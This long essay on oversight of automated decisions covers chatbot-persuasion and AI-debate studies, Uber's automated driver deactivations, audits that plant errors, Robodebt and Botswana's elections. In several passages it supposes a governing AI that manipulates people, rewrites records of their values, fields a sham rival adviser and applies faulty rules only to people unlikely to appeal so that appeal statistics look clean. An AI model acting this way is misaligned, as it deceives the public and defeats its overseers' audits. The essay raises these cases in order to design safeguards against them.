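A dated record of what people cared about before they spoke to the AI would show which of their views had changed. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried this with 53 people at a university in Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a neutral chatbot.

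When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people contributed to these figures. Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people did not notice the influence, but the evidence is indirect.

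The chatbot tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones, but extreme answers also tend to move towards the middle when people simply answer twice. This could explain some of the apparent persuasion in the study, and any such record would have the same weakness. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out this explanation, but randomly choosing the direction of persuasion would have been a stronger safeguard.

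A record of the resident's answers cannot show whether a change was for the worse. An interviewer could show her the old answer, ask what changed her mind, and check her reasons against independent evidence. Comparing her with people kept away from the AI would help separate its influence from ordinary changes of opinion. People who grew up under the AI, though, would have no earlier answer to record.

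### Rival AI advisers

Another approach is to let a second AI argue the opposite case. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged a factual claim before and after discussing it with AI advisers. With two opposed advisers, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With one adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When a lone adviser argued against a correct judgment, the person's judgment was still correct afterwards only 49% of the time.

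Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with less familiar scientific topics and a stronger model. Debate raised people's accuracy in choosing between two answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. Even after hearing both sides, people were wrong more than four times in ten. Weaker AI models did not reliably benefit from debate when they acted as judges, so people could not safely leave the judging to them.

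Both studies used questions with known answers, but there is no known answer to whether a housing allowance is fair. A rival adviser could still point out facts and arguments that the governing AI had left out, though it would need access to the same data and an equal chance to speak. If the number of claims is what persuades people, an adviser limited to 12 would struggle against one that could make 37, even if the first had the better case.

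### Measuring persuasion under a governing AI

If a governing AI ran the schools, the news and medical advice, there would be no group free of its influence to compare others with. It might alter a stored record of people's values, or persuade them that their old answers were naive. It might also supply a rival adviser. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, found that people changed their attitudes more when a second AI in the conversation gave in to the persuader and less when it resisted. A sham opponent that argued for a while and then conceded could therefore serve the governing AI better than no opponent. To guard against this, people would have to record their values before the AI took power and store the answers where it could not change them. They would also need an adviser that someone else built and controlled, and that the governing AI could not switch off.

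## Uber drivers and the right to a human review

Someone who objects to a decision needs a sincere opinion, permission to state it, and somebody who can reverse the decision. When a computer made the decision, European law often entitles the person affected to have a human review it. Uber drivers in London and France have spent years in dispute with the company over what that right requires.

### From the first complaints to the fine

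Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how its European drivers drove and how passengers rated them. It suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, the Dutch data protection authority says, to permanent removal. Suspended drivers earned nothing through Uber until it reopened their accounts.

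London drivers, supported by their union, sued Uber in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that software makes alone, so the outcome depended largely on whether a person had really taken part in making them. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases against Uber and its rival Ola. One concerned four drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud.

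Uber told the court that its software took only the first step and that two members of its risk team made the final decision. It said internal rules required them to consider facts beyond those the software supplied. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court rejected this account for three of the four drivers. Uber had not shown how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anybody had contacted the three or asked for their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver in person before the removal, so the court thought real human involvement was plausible in that case.

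Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, reports that the appeal judges overturned the lower court on this point and found the reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had contacted after blocking their accounts. Uber may have had careful reviewers and kept poor records, but neither the drivers nor the judges could have known that.

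The court also ordered Uber to explain its decisions to the drivers. In October 2023, a lower court found that the company had not complied in two drivers' cases, and the penalties came to €584,000, according to the drivers' union, ADCU.

In France, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained on behalf of 171 drivers in 2020 to CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), its notice of the outcome, reports that the case passed to the Dutch data protection authority, again because of Uber's headquarters. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU, and ruled on the automated decisions only after that.

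On 21 August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, the second largest under the GDPR. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, describe two violations. Uber had let software deactivate accounts with no human assessment, and it had not told drivers enough about how this worked. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at the decisions first.

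Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. It also said that few drivers were affected, citing the 126 it deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) also reports Uber's claims that the practices ended years ago and that drivers can now dispute a suspension and have a person review it.

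The fine reflects Uber's size. The maximum is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and this fine came to 1.85% of Uber's turnover for 2025. Uber has appealed, so the decision is not final and the company may never pay the full amount. The trade publication PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis showing that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

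The Dutch authority accepts that Uber has stopped the practice. This is a change of course, not just relief for the people who complained, but it is unclear how far their complaints caused it. Uber changed its system after the French drivers complained but well before the fine, and it may have had other reasons. The fine does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

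### What Article 22 grants

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing an income counts, as would a bank's automatic refusal of a loan, but a program that only picks which advertisement someone sees would usually fall outside the rule.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. All three exceptions require safeguards. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes that the contract and consent exceptions expressly let the person contest the decision with a human being. A law that authorises automation must provide suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them, which leaves governments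 more discretion than companies.

A person can contest a decision only if she knows why it went against her. Metikoš (2023) argues in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") that the Amsterdam court largely accepted this. The court required Uber and Ola to disclose the factors their systems had considered and roughly how much each counted, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The companies objected that this would expose trade secrets and, in Uber's case, help fraudsters. The court replied that such concerns could justify withholding some details but not everything.

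However, the court held that drivers have this right to an explanation only when software makes the decision alone. If a person takes a real part in it, the driver loses both that right and the protection of Article 22. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and prefers the broader reading that the Austrian data protection authority adopted in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company can reduce its obligations to drivers by adding a reviewer, so courts have to find out what the reviewer actually does. According to Mondaq's *Une Nouvelle Sanction De La Société UBER*, the 2023 SCHUFA ruling by the EU's highest court means that a company can't avoid Article 22 simply by describing its software as an aid to human decisions.

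The EU's AI Act will cover some of these mixed cases. Systems that evaluate workers, allocate their tasks or support disciplinary decisions may count as high-risk even if a person formally decides. Article 14 deals with human oversight, and according to the National Law Review, the person responsible must be able to understand the system's output, assess it critically and, where appropriate, disregard or reverse it. Metikoš complained in 2023 that the draft Act gave affected people no right to an explanation, a subject the final Act deals with in Article 86. The requirements for this class of high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027.

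The United Kingdom loosened its rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation there can now automate a significant decision on the basis of a legitimate interest, which is not enough in the EU. It must still tell people about the decision and give them a way to contest it, including a human review. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions for automated decisions. PPC Land reports that the proposal would let a company leave a decision to software even if a person could make it.

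Human review is much easier to provide for rare decisions than for frequent ones. Uber could probably have had someone check the 126 removals for low ratings in 2021. But in a collective claim entered in the Dutch court register, Rechtspraak, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 whenever its software sets a driver's pay for a trip or chooses who gets the trip. No company could employ enough people to review each of those decisions. If the claim succeeded, Uber would need an exception for most of them and would provide human review only to drivers who asked for it.

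Drivers would need to know they could ask for a human review. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

### What a reviewer needs

European guidance says that the reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 adds that reviewers must use this authority when a case calls for it. Both requirements are hard to confirm from an organisation chart, and a regulator can learn more by looking at five things separately.

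| The reviewer needs | A way to check |
|---|---|
| Information | See whether the file holds anything the software did not supply, such as the driver's own account |
| Time | Divide the hours worked by the number of cases closed |
| Competence | Ask her what evidence would show that the recommendation was wrong |
| Authority | See whether her reversals take effect without a manager's approval |
| Incentive | Compare what happens to her after each kind of mistake |

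Time is the simplest of the five to measure. A reviewer who closes 240 cases in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, which is barely enough to read a trip record and too little to telephone a driver. More time would not help much if the file contained only the software's score, so a regulator has to check all five.

The reviewer's incentives may be the easiest thing to overlook. Suppose she restores the account of a driver who was cheating. He cheats again, and somebody asks her why she let him back. If she instead confirms the removal of an honest driver, he leaves and the company hears no more about it. She will learn that agreeing with the software is safer, even if nobody tells her to agree. A company could counteract this by investigating a random sample of the removals she approves as thoroughly as it investigates the accounts she restores.

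### Why reviewers may rarely disagree

The obvious statistic to ask for is the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers reverse. A rate close to zero could mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping the recommendations, or that the system is excellent and they rarely have reason to disagree with it.

Two companies can report the same override rate even if one corrects all its wrong flags and the other corrects almost none. Suppose each company flags 10,000 drivers for removal in a year, and its reviewers reverse 1% of the flags. At the first company, 100 flags were wrong, and careful reviewers found all of them. At the second, 2,000 flags were wrong, and bored reviewers reversed 100 flags roughly at random. About 20 of those would have been wrong, leaving about 1,980 honest drivers without work.

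A high rate is no better as evidence of careful review. Reviewers might reverse many flags because the system is poor, because they misunderstand it, or because they favour drivers they know. Write $e$ for the share of flags that are wrong, $c$ for the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch, and $f$ for the share of correct flags that they reverse by mistake. The override rate $o$ is then

$$o = e\,c + (1 - e)\,f$$

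Only $o$ appears in the company's records. Many combinations of the other three numbers produce the same $o$, so counting overrides cannot show which one is correct.

### Planting errors

An auditor can measure $c$ directly by planting errors. She takes old cases in which a thorough investigation has established the truth, changes some of the recommendations so that they are wrong, and slips the cases into the reviewers' ordinary queue. For example, a file might recommend removing a driver for a long detour although it also contains a notice that the direct road was closed. The reviewers don't know which cases are hers. She intercepts their decisions on these cases before they take effect, so no driver loses an account because of the test. She also includes old cases with correct recommendations to measure $f$. Rearranging the equation then gives the share of real flags that are wrong:

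$$e = \frac{o - f}{c - f}$$

Suppose a company flags 10,000 drivers and its reviewers reverse 300 of them, an override rate of 3%. The auditor plants 200 wrong recommendations and 2,000 correct ones. The reviewers reverse 50 of the wrong ones, so $c$ is 0.25, and 20 of the correct ones, so $f$ is 0.01. The share of real flags that were wrong is

$$e = \frac{0.03 - 0.01}{0.25 - 0.01} \approx 0.083$$

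or about 8.3%. The table compares this with what she would have concluded if the reviewers had caught 180 of the 200 planted errors.

| Among 10,000 real flags | Reviewers catch 25% of planted errors | Reviewers catch 90% of planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 833 | 225 |
| Wrong flags that reviewers reverse | 208 | 202 |
| Correct flags that reviewers reverse | 92 | 98 |
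| Honest drivers removed | 625 | about 22 |

Without the planted cases, the company could point to 300 reversals as proof that its reviewers think for themselves. With them, the auditor can estimate whether about 22 honest drivers or 625 lost their accounts anyway. If the reviewers catch 25%, chance alone means that the true share of wrong flags could be anywhere from about 5% to 11%. The estimate is especially sensitive to $f$, because reversals of correct flags can make up a large part of a low override rate, which is why the auditor needs so many correct cases.

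The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch planted errors about as often as real ones. They may not, because an auditor can plant only mistakes she has thought of, and people who build a test tend to choose obvious ones. If the real errors are subtler, $c$ will be too high and $e$ too low, and the system will look better than it is. Reviewers may also pay more attention once they hear about the test. The test would then not measure how carefully they worked before, but drivers would benefit if the extra attention lasted.

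Planted errors can also help the auditor find the cause of poor review. She can prepare some cases in which the file contradicts the recommendation, and others in which only a conversation with the driver would reveal the mistake. Someone would have to play the driver in the second kind, because a real driver would have to answer questions about a made-up accusation. If reviewers catch the first kind and miss the second, they are reading the files carefully but not talking to the drivers. If they miss both, she could give a randomly chosen half of the reviewers twice as long per case to see whether time was the problem.

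Another test is to hide the recommendation. If reviewers would remove 60% of flagged drivers when they see only the evidence, but 97% of similar drivers when they also see the software's recommendation, the recommendation is changing the outcome in many cases. The reviewers may still be right to follow it, because the software may detect fraud more accurately than they do. To find out, the auditor would need cases where she already knew whether the driver had committed fraud.

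### Human review under a governing AI

A reviewer who cannot judge a governing AI's reasoning can only approve its decisions or guess. If she approves everything, $c$ and $f$ are both zero, and if she guesses, they are equal because she reverses right and wrong decisions equally often. Either way, $c - f$ is zero and her overrides contain no information about how often the AI is wrong, however much time and authority she has. Planted errors would reveal that she cannot judge the decisions, but only for mistakes the auditors understood, so Rost's doubt about appeals applies to audits too. Reviewers could still correct many errors of fact, such as a wrong figure for a tenant's income, which they can check against her payslips. They would find it much harder to review a decision to cut the allowance across a whole district if the AI justified it with a forecast that nobody else could check.

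## Robodebt: people won their appeals and the policy went on

Even a careful reviewer who can reverse decisions corrects only the case in front of her. Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. An independent tribunal rejected the scheme's method in hundreds of cases, but the government kept using it on everyone else.

### How averaging created false debts

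A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight. She reported her earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits agency, but her employer reported them to the tax office as a total for a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt compared the two reports. If they disagreed and the person did not explain why, the software averaged the employer's total over the fortnights in the period and treated the average as her actual income for each one. It recorded an overpayment for every fortnight in which that average was high enough to reduce her benefit.

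Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit of A$550 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. Mia works in a warehouse for 13 fortnights, earns A$2,000 in each and claims nothing. Then the job ends. For the other 13 fortnights of the year she earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives the full A$550. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 and gives the whole year as the period. Spread over 26 fortnights, that comes to A$1,000 each, so the software treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight when she was out of work. The alleged overpayment, in dollars, is

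$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1000 - 100) = 5850$$

The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to A$6,435. Mia owes nothing.

Averaging works for people who earn about the same all year, but many benefit claimants do not. Austaxpolicy, summarising an expert report on the scheme, points out that students fare particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

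The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme worked and why it lasted. Extracts from its report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describe how the scheme shifted the burden of proof onto benefit recipients. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined a person's file, spoke to her and could require information from her employer before deciding whether she had a debt. Under Robodebt, she had to go online and disprove a figure that nobody had checked, sometimes for work she had done five years earlier, when she had been given no reason to keep her payslips. If she failed to respond, or Centrelink did not accept her evidence, Centrelink calculated the debt from her average income. It could then hold back part of her benefit, take her tax refund or send debt collectors. A Centrelink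 worker told a journalist in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the automated result against evidence the person had already supplied.

According to the federal judge in a later class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had probably been overpaid at some point, but an average could not show whether they had, or by how much. The government's own pilot had suggested that about 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

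### Hundreds of rulings and no appeal

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace an agency's decision with its own. The Royal Commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because Centrelink had calculated it by averaging. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports these figures and the rulings of Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. He ruled in March 2017 that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and ruled the same way in four more cases that year.

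Each ruling applied to only one person's debt. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, did not appeal Carney's rulings or the similar ones that followed, and it kept averaging income. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so someone who received a debt notice in 2018 had no easy way to learn that others had already successfully challenged the same calculation. In September 2017, Carney learned by email that he would not be reappointed to the tribunal. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that anyone had removed him to prevent scrutiny.

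Murphy said that the government should have heeded the rulings against it or appealed them to a court. It did neither, so it kept the method without ever having to defend it in public. The department could have argued that a government cannot rewrite national policy each time one tribunal member disagrees with it, and that 114 decisions had gone its way. But Holmes found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law, and a department that thinks a ruling is wrong can ask a higher body to decide.

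Some of this may have been neglect. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch testified that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, although the staff had other work. She also had not read the 2014 legal advice that averaging would be unlawful. The Royal Commission found that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal rulings or bringing important ones to senior officials.

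Neglect does not explain everything. According to extracts that Self Employed Australia collected, two departments misled the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, when he looked into the scheme in early 2017. The Department of Social Services concealed the 2014 legal advice from his office. In 2018 Carney published an article attacking the scheme, and the same department asked an outside law firm for its opinion. The firm advised in an August draft that the law did not permit averaging, but nobody finalised the draft or acted on it. Senior officials judged the scheme by the number of reviews it completed and the money it appeared to save, and it was doing well by those measures.

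### The case that changed the rule

Deanna Amato, a local government employee, did not know Centrelink was claiming a debt from her until January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. Carney (2019) recounts that Centrelink had sent its letters to her old address. Centrelink said she owed A$2,754 for a student benefit she had received in 2012.

Amato sued in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service. Centrelink then recalculated the debt at A$1.48 and wiped it. The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019) quotes her as saying she was stunned at how easy this was once she took legal action.

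Amato now had what she would have won at the tribunal, and the case could have ended there, but her lawyers continued it. On 25 November 2019 the government conceded in a letter to the court that averaging her income, adding a penalty and seizing her refund had all been unlawful. Victoria Legal Aid reports that the government also agreed to pay her A$92 in interest. On 27 November the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, a change that an internal Centrelink email had announced on 19 November.

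Wiping Amato's debt gave relief to one person and cost the government A$2,752.52 in lost claims. Abandoning averaging was a change of course, because it also affected people who had never complained, and it put more than a billion dollars in doubt. An agency that wants to keep a faulty rule therefore has good reason to be generous to anyone who challenges it.

Hundreds of tribunal losses had not forced that larger concession. A Federal Court judgment would have been public, and the government could not have treated its reasoning as one tribunal member's opinion. Amato also had lawyers who wanted a ruling on the method as well as her money back. The government was also under other pressure. *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020) notes that the scheme stopped after years of public criticism, and lawyers filed the class action on the same day as the internal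 email.

### Finding and repaying the others

Changing a rule does not by itself help people who have already paid. In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. It provided A$112 million, including legal costs, mainly as interest on the money the government had taken. Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021), in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*, point out that almost a third of the people in the class action received none of this money. Murphy thought that ministers and senior officials should have seen the problem with averaging, but he saw little evidence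 that they had known the scheme was unlawful. He said that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

Two years later, the Royal Commission, which had powers to obtain documents and question officials, reached a harsher conclusion, finding dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of legal foundation. That evidence allowed the claimants to reopen their settlement and add a claim for misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who misuse their power knowing that they are acting unlawfully or not caring whether they are. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved the agreement on 23 June 2026 and set aside the main orders of 2021. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone the government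 had pursued. Beach noted many documented deaths connected with the debts.

The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, most of it cancelled or refunded debts. The government could send refunds because it had records of whom it had charged, but people had to register for a share of the later A$475 million in compensation. Beach admitted some people who had missed the deadline and reinstated 531 who had earlier opted out of the class action. Any compensation left over goes back to the government, so it still matters who hears about the settlement and manages to apply.

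Punishing officials has taken longer still. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate because, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*, it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. It later took up the referrals, but confined its investigation to particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026). Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises it for hearing all 39 witnesses in private.

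It is less clear whether the government now responds differently when it loses at the tribunal. The Royal Commission recommended that departments tell senior officials about important tribunal rulings, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier decisions with significant legal conclusions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. However, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that most had no agency-wide approach to learning from the tribunal's decisions. In October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another group of debts using its own reading of the law, although a tribunal decision two months earlier had cast doubt on that reading.

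### From grievance to remedy

The sociolegal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described in 1980–81 how an injury becomes a dispute. A person must first recognise that something has harmed her (naming), then hold somebody else responsible (blaming), and then ask that person or body for a remedy (claiming). A dispute begins only when the other side rejects the claim, and most injuries never get that far.

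Robodebt hindered people at every step. Amato could not name the harm because she never received the letters describing it. Someone who received the letter might assume that a government computer had calculated her debt correctly, or blame herself for throwing away her payslips. Even if she blamed Centrelink, she might be too ill or too frightened of debt collectors to appeal.

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 wrong decisions over four years, at an even rate. Half the people affected notice that something is wrong. Of those, 60% blame the agency, and 10% of the people who blame it appeal. The tribunal gets 80% of the appeals right. The number of corrected decisions is

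$$100{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 2{,}400$$

An official could truthfully report that four out of five wronged people who appealed had won, even though 97.6% of the wrong decisions still stood. A perfect tribunal would raise the number of corrections only to 3,000. If publishing the rulings persuaded 90% of the people who had noticed a problem to blame the agency, and 30% of those to appeal, a tribunal that still corrected only four in five of the wrong decisions appealed would correct 10,800.

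Changing the rule has a far larger effect. The next table shows the results at the original rates if an agency that reopens old cases finds 95% of the people whose cases are still wrongly decided.

| What the agency does | Wrong decisions made | Corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule for four years and corrects only successful appeals | 100,000 | 2,400 | 97,600 |
| Drops the rule after one year but leaves old cases alone | 25,000 | 600 | 24,400 |
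| Drops the rule after one year and reopens old cases | 25,000 | 23,780 | 1,220 |
| Keeps the rule for four years, then reopens old cases | 100,000 | 95,120 | 4,880 |

Robodebt most resembles the bottom row. The final count of corrections looks good in that row, but by then some people have spent years without the money and may have been evicted, which a refund can't reverse.

### Why the share of appeals won is hard to interpret

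The tribunal rejected averaging in 431 of the 545 cases that the Royal Commission counted, or 79%. The share of all Robodebt debts that were inaccurate may have been different, because people who appeal differ from those who do not. They may have kept better records, or had larger debts or clearer cases. The small number of appeals also does not show that everyone else's debt was correct.

Settlements distort the figures further. The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the disputes courts decide aren't typical of all disputes. A hearing costs money, so if both sides can see who will probably win, they have reason to settle. The remaining cases tend to be close, and each side wins about half of them, whether the original decisions were mostly good or mostly bad.

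Suppose 1,000 people appeal against an agency's decisions. In 600 cases the agency sees that it will lose and settles. Another 300 people realise that their cases are weak and withdraw. The tribunal hears the other 100 cases and finds for the person in 50. The next year the agency makes far fewer mistakes and settles only 100 cases, while the numbers of withdrawals, hearings and wins stay the same. The success rate at the tribunal is 50% in both years, although the agency has greatly improved.

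Priest and Klein's even split also depends on both sides having about as much to lose. An agency that fears a ruling against its whole method has more at stake than a single claimant. It can settle the cases it might lose and fight only those it expects to win, which will make its record look excellent. A visitor checking the governing AI's annual report would therefore need the number and terms of the settlements as well as the rulings. The Ombudsman found that Australian agencies made particularly poor use of information about cases that ended without a ruling.

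### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa's challengers attacked the rule directly. The Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government launched in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with no income or other grant. New regulations in April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the results of automated checks final. In an article carried by allAfrica, the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that the system could treat any deposit in an applicant's bank account as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. It also relied on outdated databases that could list unemployed people as having jobs. People it rejected could appeal only online.

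The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Some of the fall may have had other causes, and the figures do not show how many of those who lost the grant were entitled to it. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks.

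A case like this can help people who would never have appealed for themselves, but a government can also delay relief for all of them at once by appealing. The South African government did appeal, and in August 2026 the case was still waiting for a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal. Unlike the Australian department, though, the government has to defend its method in public, before judges whose ruling will apply to everyone.

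### Three things to measure

Robodebt suggests three indicators of whether challenges can change a policy.

One measure is the share of wronged people who challenge the decision. The Royal Commission's 545 tribunal cases come to about one for every 800 people with a debt, though that leaves out anyone who persuaded Centrelink to change its decision without a hearing. Usually nobody knows how many people an agency has wronged. An independent office could estimate the number by reinvestigating a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody challenged. If it found 150 errors in a sample of 500, about 30% of all decisions would be wrong, give or take 4 percentage points. For an agency that had made 100,000 decisions, that would mean roughly 30,000 wronged people. If 600 of them had appealed, the share would be 2%.

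Another measure is the time between the first successful challenge and the change of rule. Averaging ended 32 months after Carney's first ruling, and the tribunal had begun to reject averaged debts the year before that ruling. An agency could make this figure look better by settling early cases before a ruling. The count should therefore begin when the agency first gives way to someone who has challenged the rule, even if it admits nothing.

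Last, an auditor should check whether the agency finds and repays the people it wronged earlier. The Australian government returned about 99% of the money it had collected, but some people had been without it for several years. The auditor should record the delay as well as the amount, and check separately for people who have moved, died or stopped claiming benefits, because they are the easiest to miss.

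### Appeals under a governing AI

A department can plausibly say it lacks the staff to read 13,000 rulings a year or search old files for people it has wronged. A governing AI could probably do both within hours, so it would not have that excuse if it granted an appeal but kept the rule and did not look for others in the same position. It might also predict who was likely to appeal, decide those people's cases correctly from the start, and apply the faulty rule only to people unlikely to appeal. Appeals would then become rare, and appeal statistics would look reassuring. An independent office could detect this by reinvestigating a random sample of decisions, provided it chose the sample itself and the AI did not know in advance which cases it would pick.

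## Botswana: what an unbroken record of victories cannot show

The Australian government could abandon income averaging and keep its power to make rules. A ruling party that leaves office gives up that power, and for 58 years nobody knew whether Botswana's would do so. The Botswana Democratic Party (BDP) won the election of 1965, governed from independence in 1966, and won the next eleven general elections. Opposition parties campaigned openly, and most analysts considered the voting free and fair. On 30 October 2024, the BDP fell from 38 seats to four in a parliament with 61 elected members. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded on the morning of 1 November, and the opposition leader, Duma Boko, took the oath that afternoon.

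The numbers shocked even Boko. Anim (2025) writes in *Botswana's Misunderstood "Miracle"* that Masisi's reaction was even more surprising, because he stepped aside despite saying he had wanted to remain president. Specialists had long suspected that his party, the BDP, might not step aside if it lost. In 1988 Holm speculated that the BDP might one day have to choose between losing an election and abolishing elections, and that abolishing them "would not be surprising". Kenneth Good, an Australian political scientist whom Botswana had expelled for criticising its leaders, called the country authoritarian in a 2008 book.

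### Two rulers with the same record

Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues (1996) met this problem in *Classifying Political Regimes* when they sorted the governments of 141 countries into democracies and dictatorships. They wanted rules that anyone could apply without judging a ruler's character. Three of the rules were easy to check: voters must elect the chief executive, directly or indirectly, they must elect the legislature, and more than one party must compete. Botswana passed all three. But the opposition also had to have some chance of winning and be able to take office if it won, and in Botswana it had never won.

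A party that keeps winning elections may do so because voters like it, and would leave office if they stopped. Or it may hold elections only because it is sure to win, and would refuse to leave if it lost. The two cases look the same from outside until the party loses or calls off an election it expects to lose. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010) call them "observationally equivalent" in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, a later version of the project.

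The researchers adopted an alternation rule: they count a country as a democracy only if the people in power have lost an election and left office under the same electoral rules that brought them in. They then use what happened later to classify earlier years. Japan's Liberal Democrats governed from 1955 until they lost in 1993 and left office, so those years count as democratic. Malaysia's ruling coalition failed to win a majority of votes in 1969, then declared an emergency, closed parliament and rewrote the constitution, so the researchers class Malaysia as a dictatorship from independence in 1957.

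The BDP had done neither, so the researchers classed Botswana as a dictatorship but flagged it as a possible mistake. The flag meant that they could not tell whether Botswana was a democracy, not that they thought it was half democratic, and it let other researchers reclassify the country or leave it out. In the 1996 data, the alternation rule alone determined the classification of 389 of 4,730 country-years, or about 8%. In the 2010 version, the share rose to 11.9%, mostly because of former Soviet states whose incumbents always won.

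Alvarez and colleagues calculated that where a ruling party held more than two thirds of the seats, power changed hands through an election only about 12% of the time. They used this figure to justify classifying unclear cases as dictatorships, but it is weak support, because a popular party that would give up power if it lost would also seldom lose.

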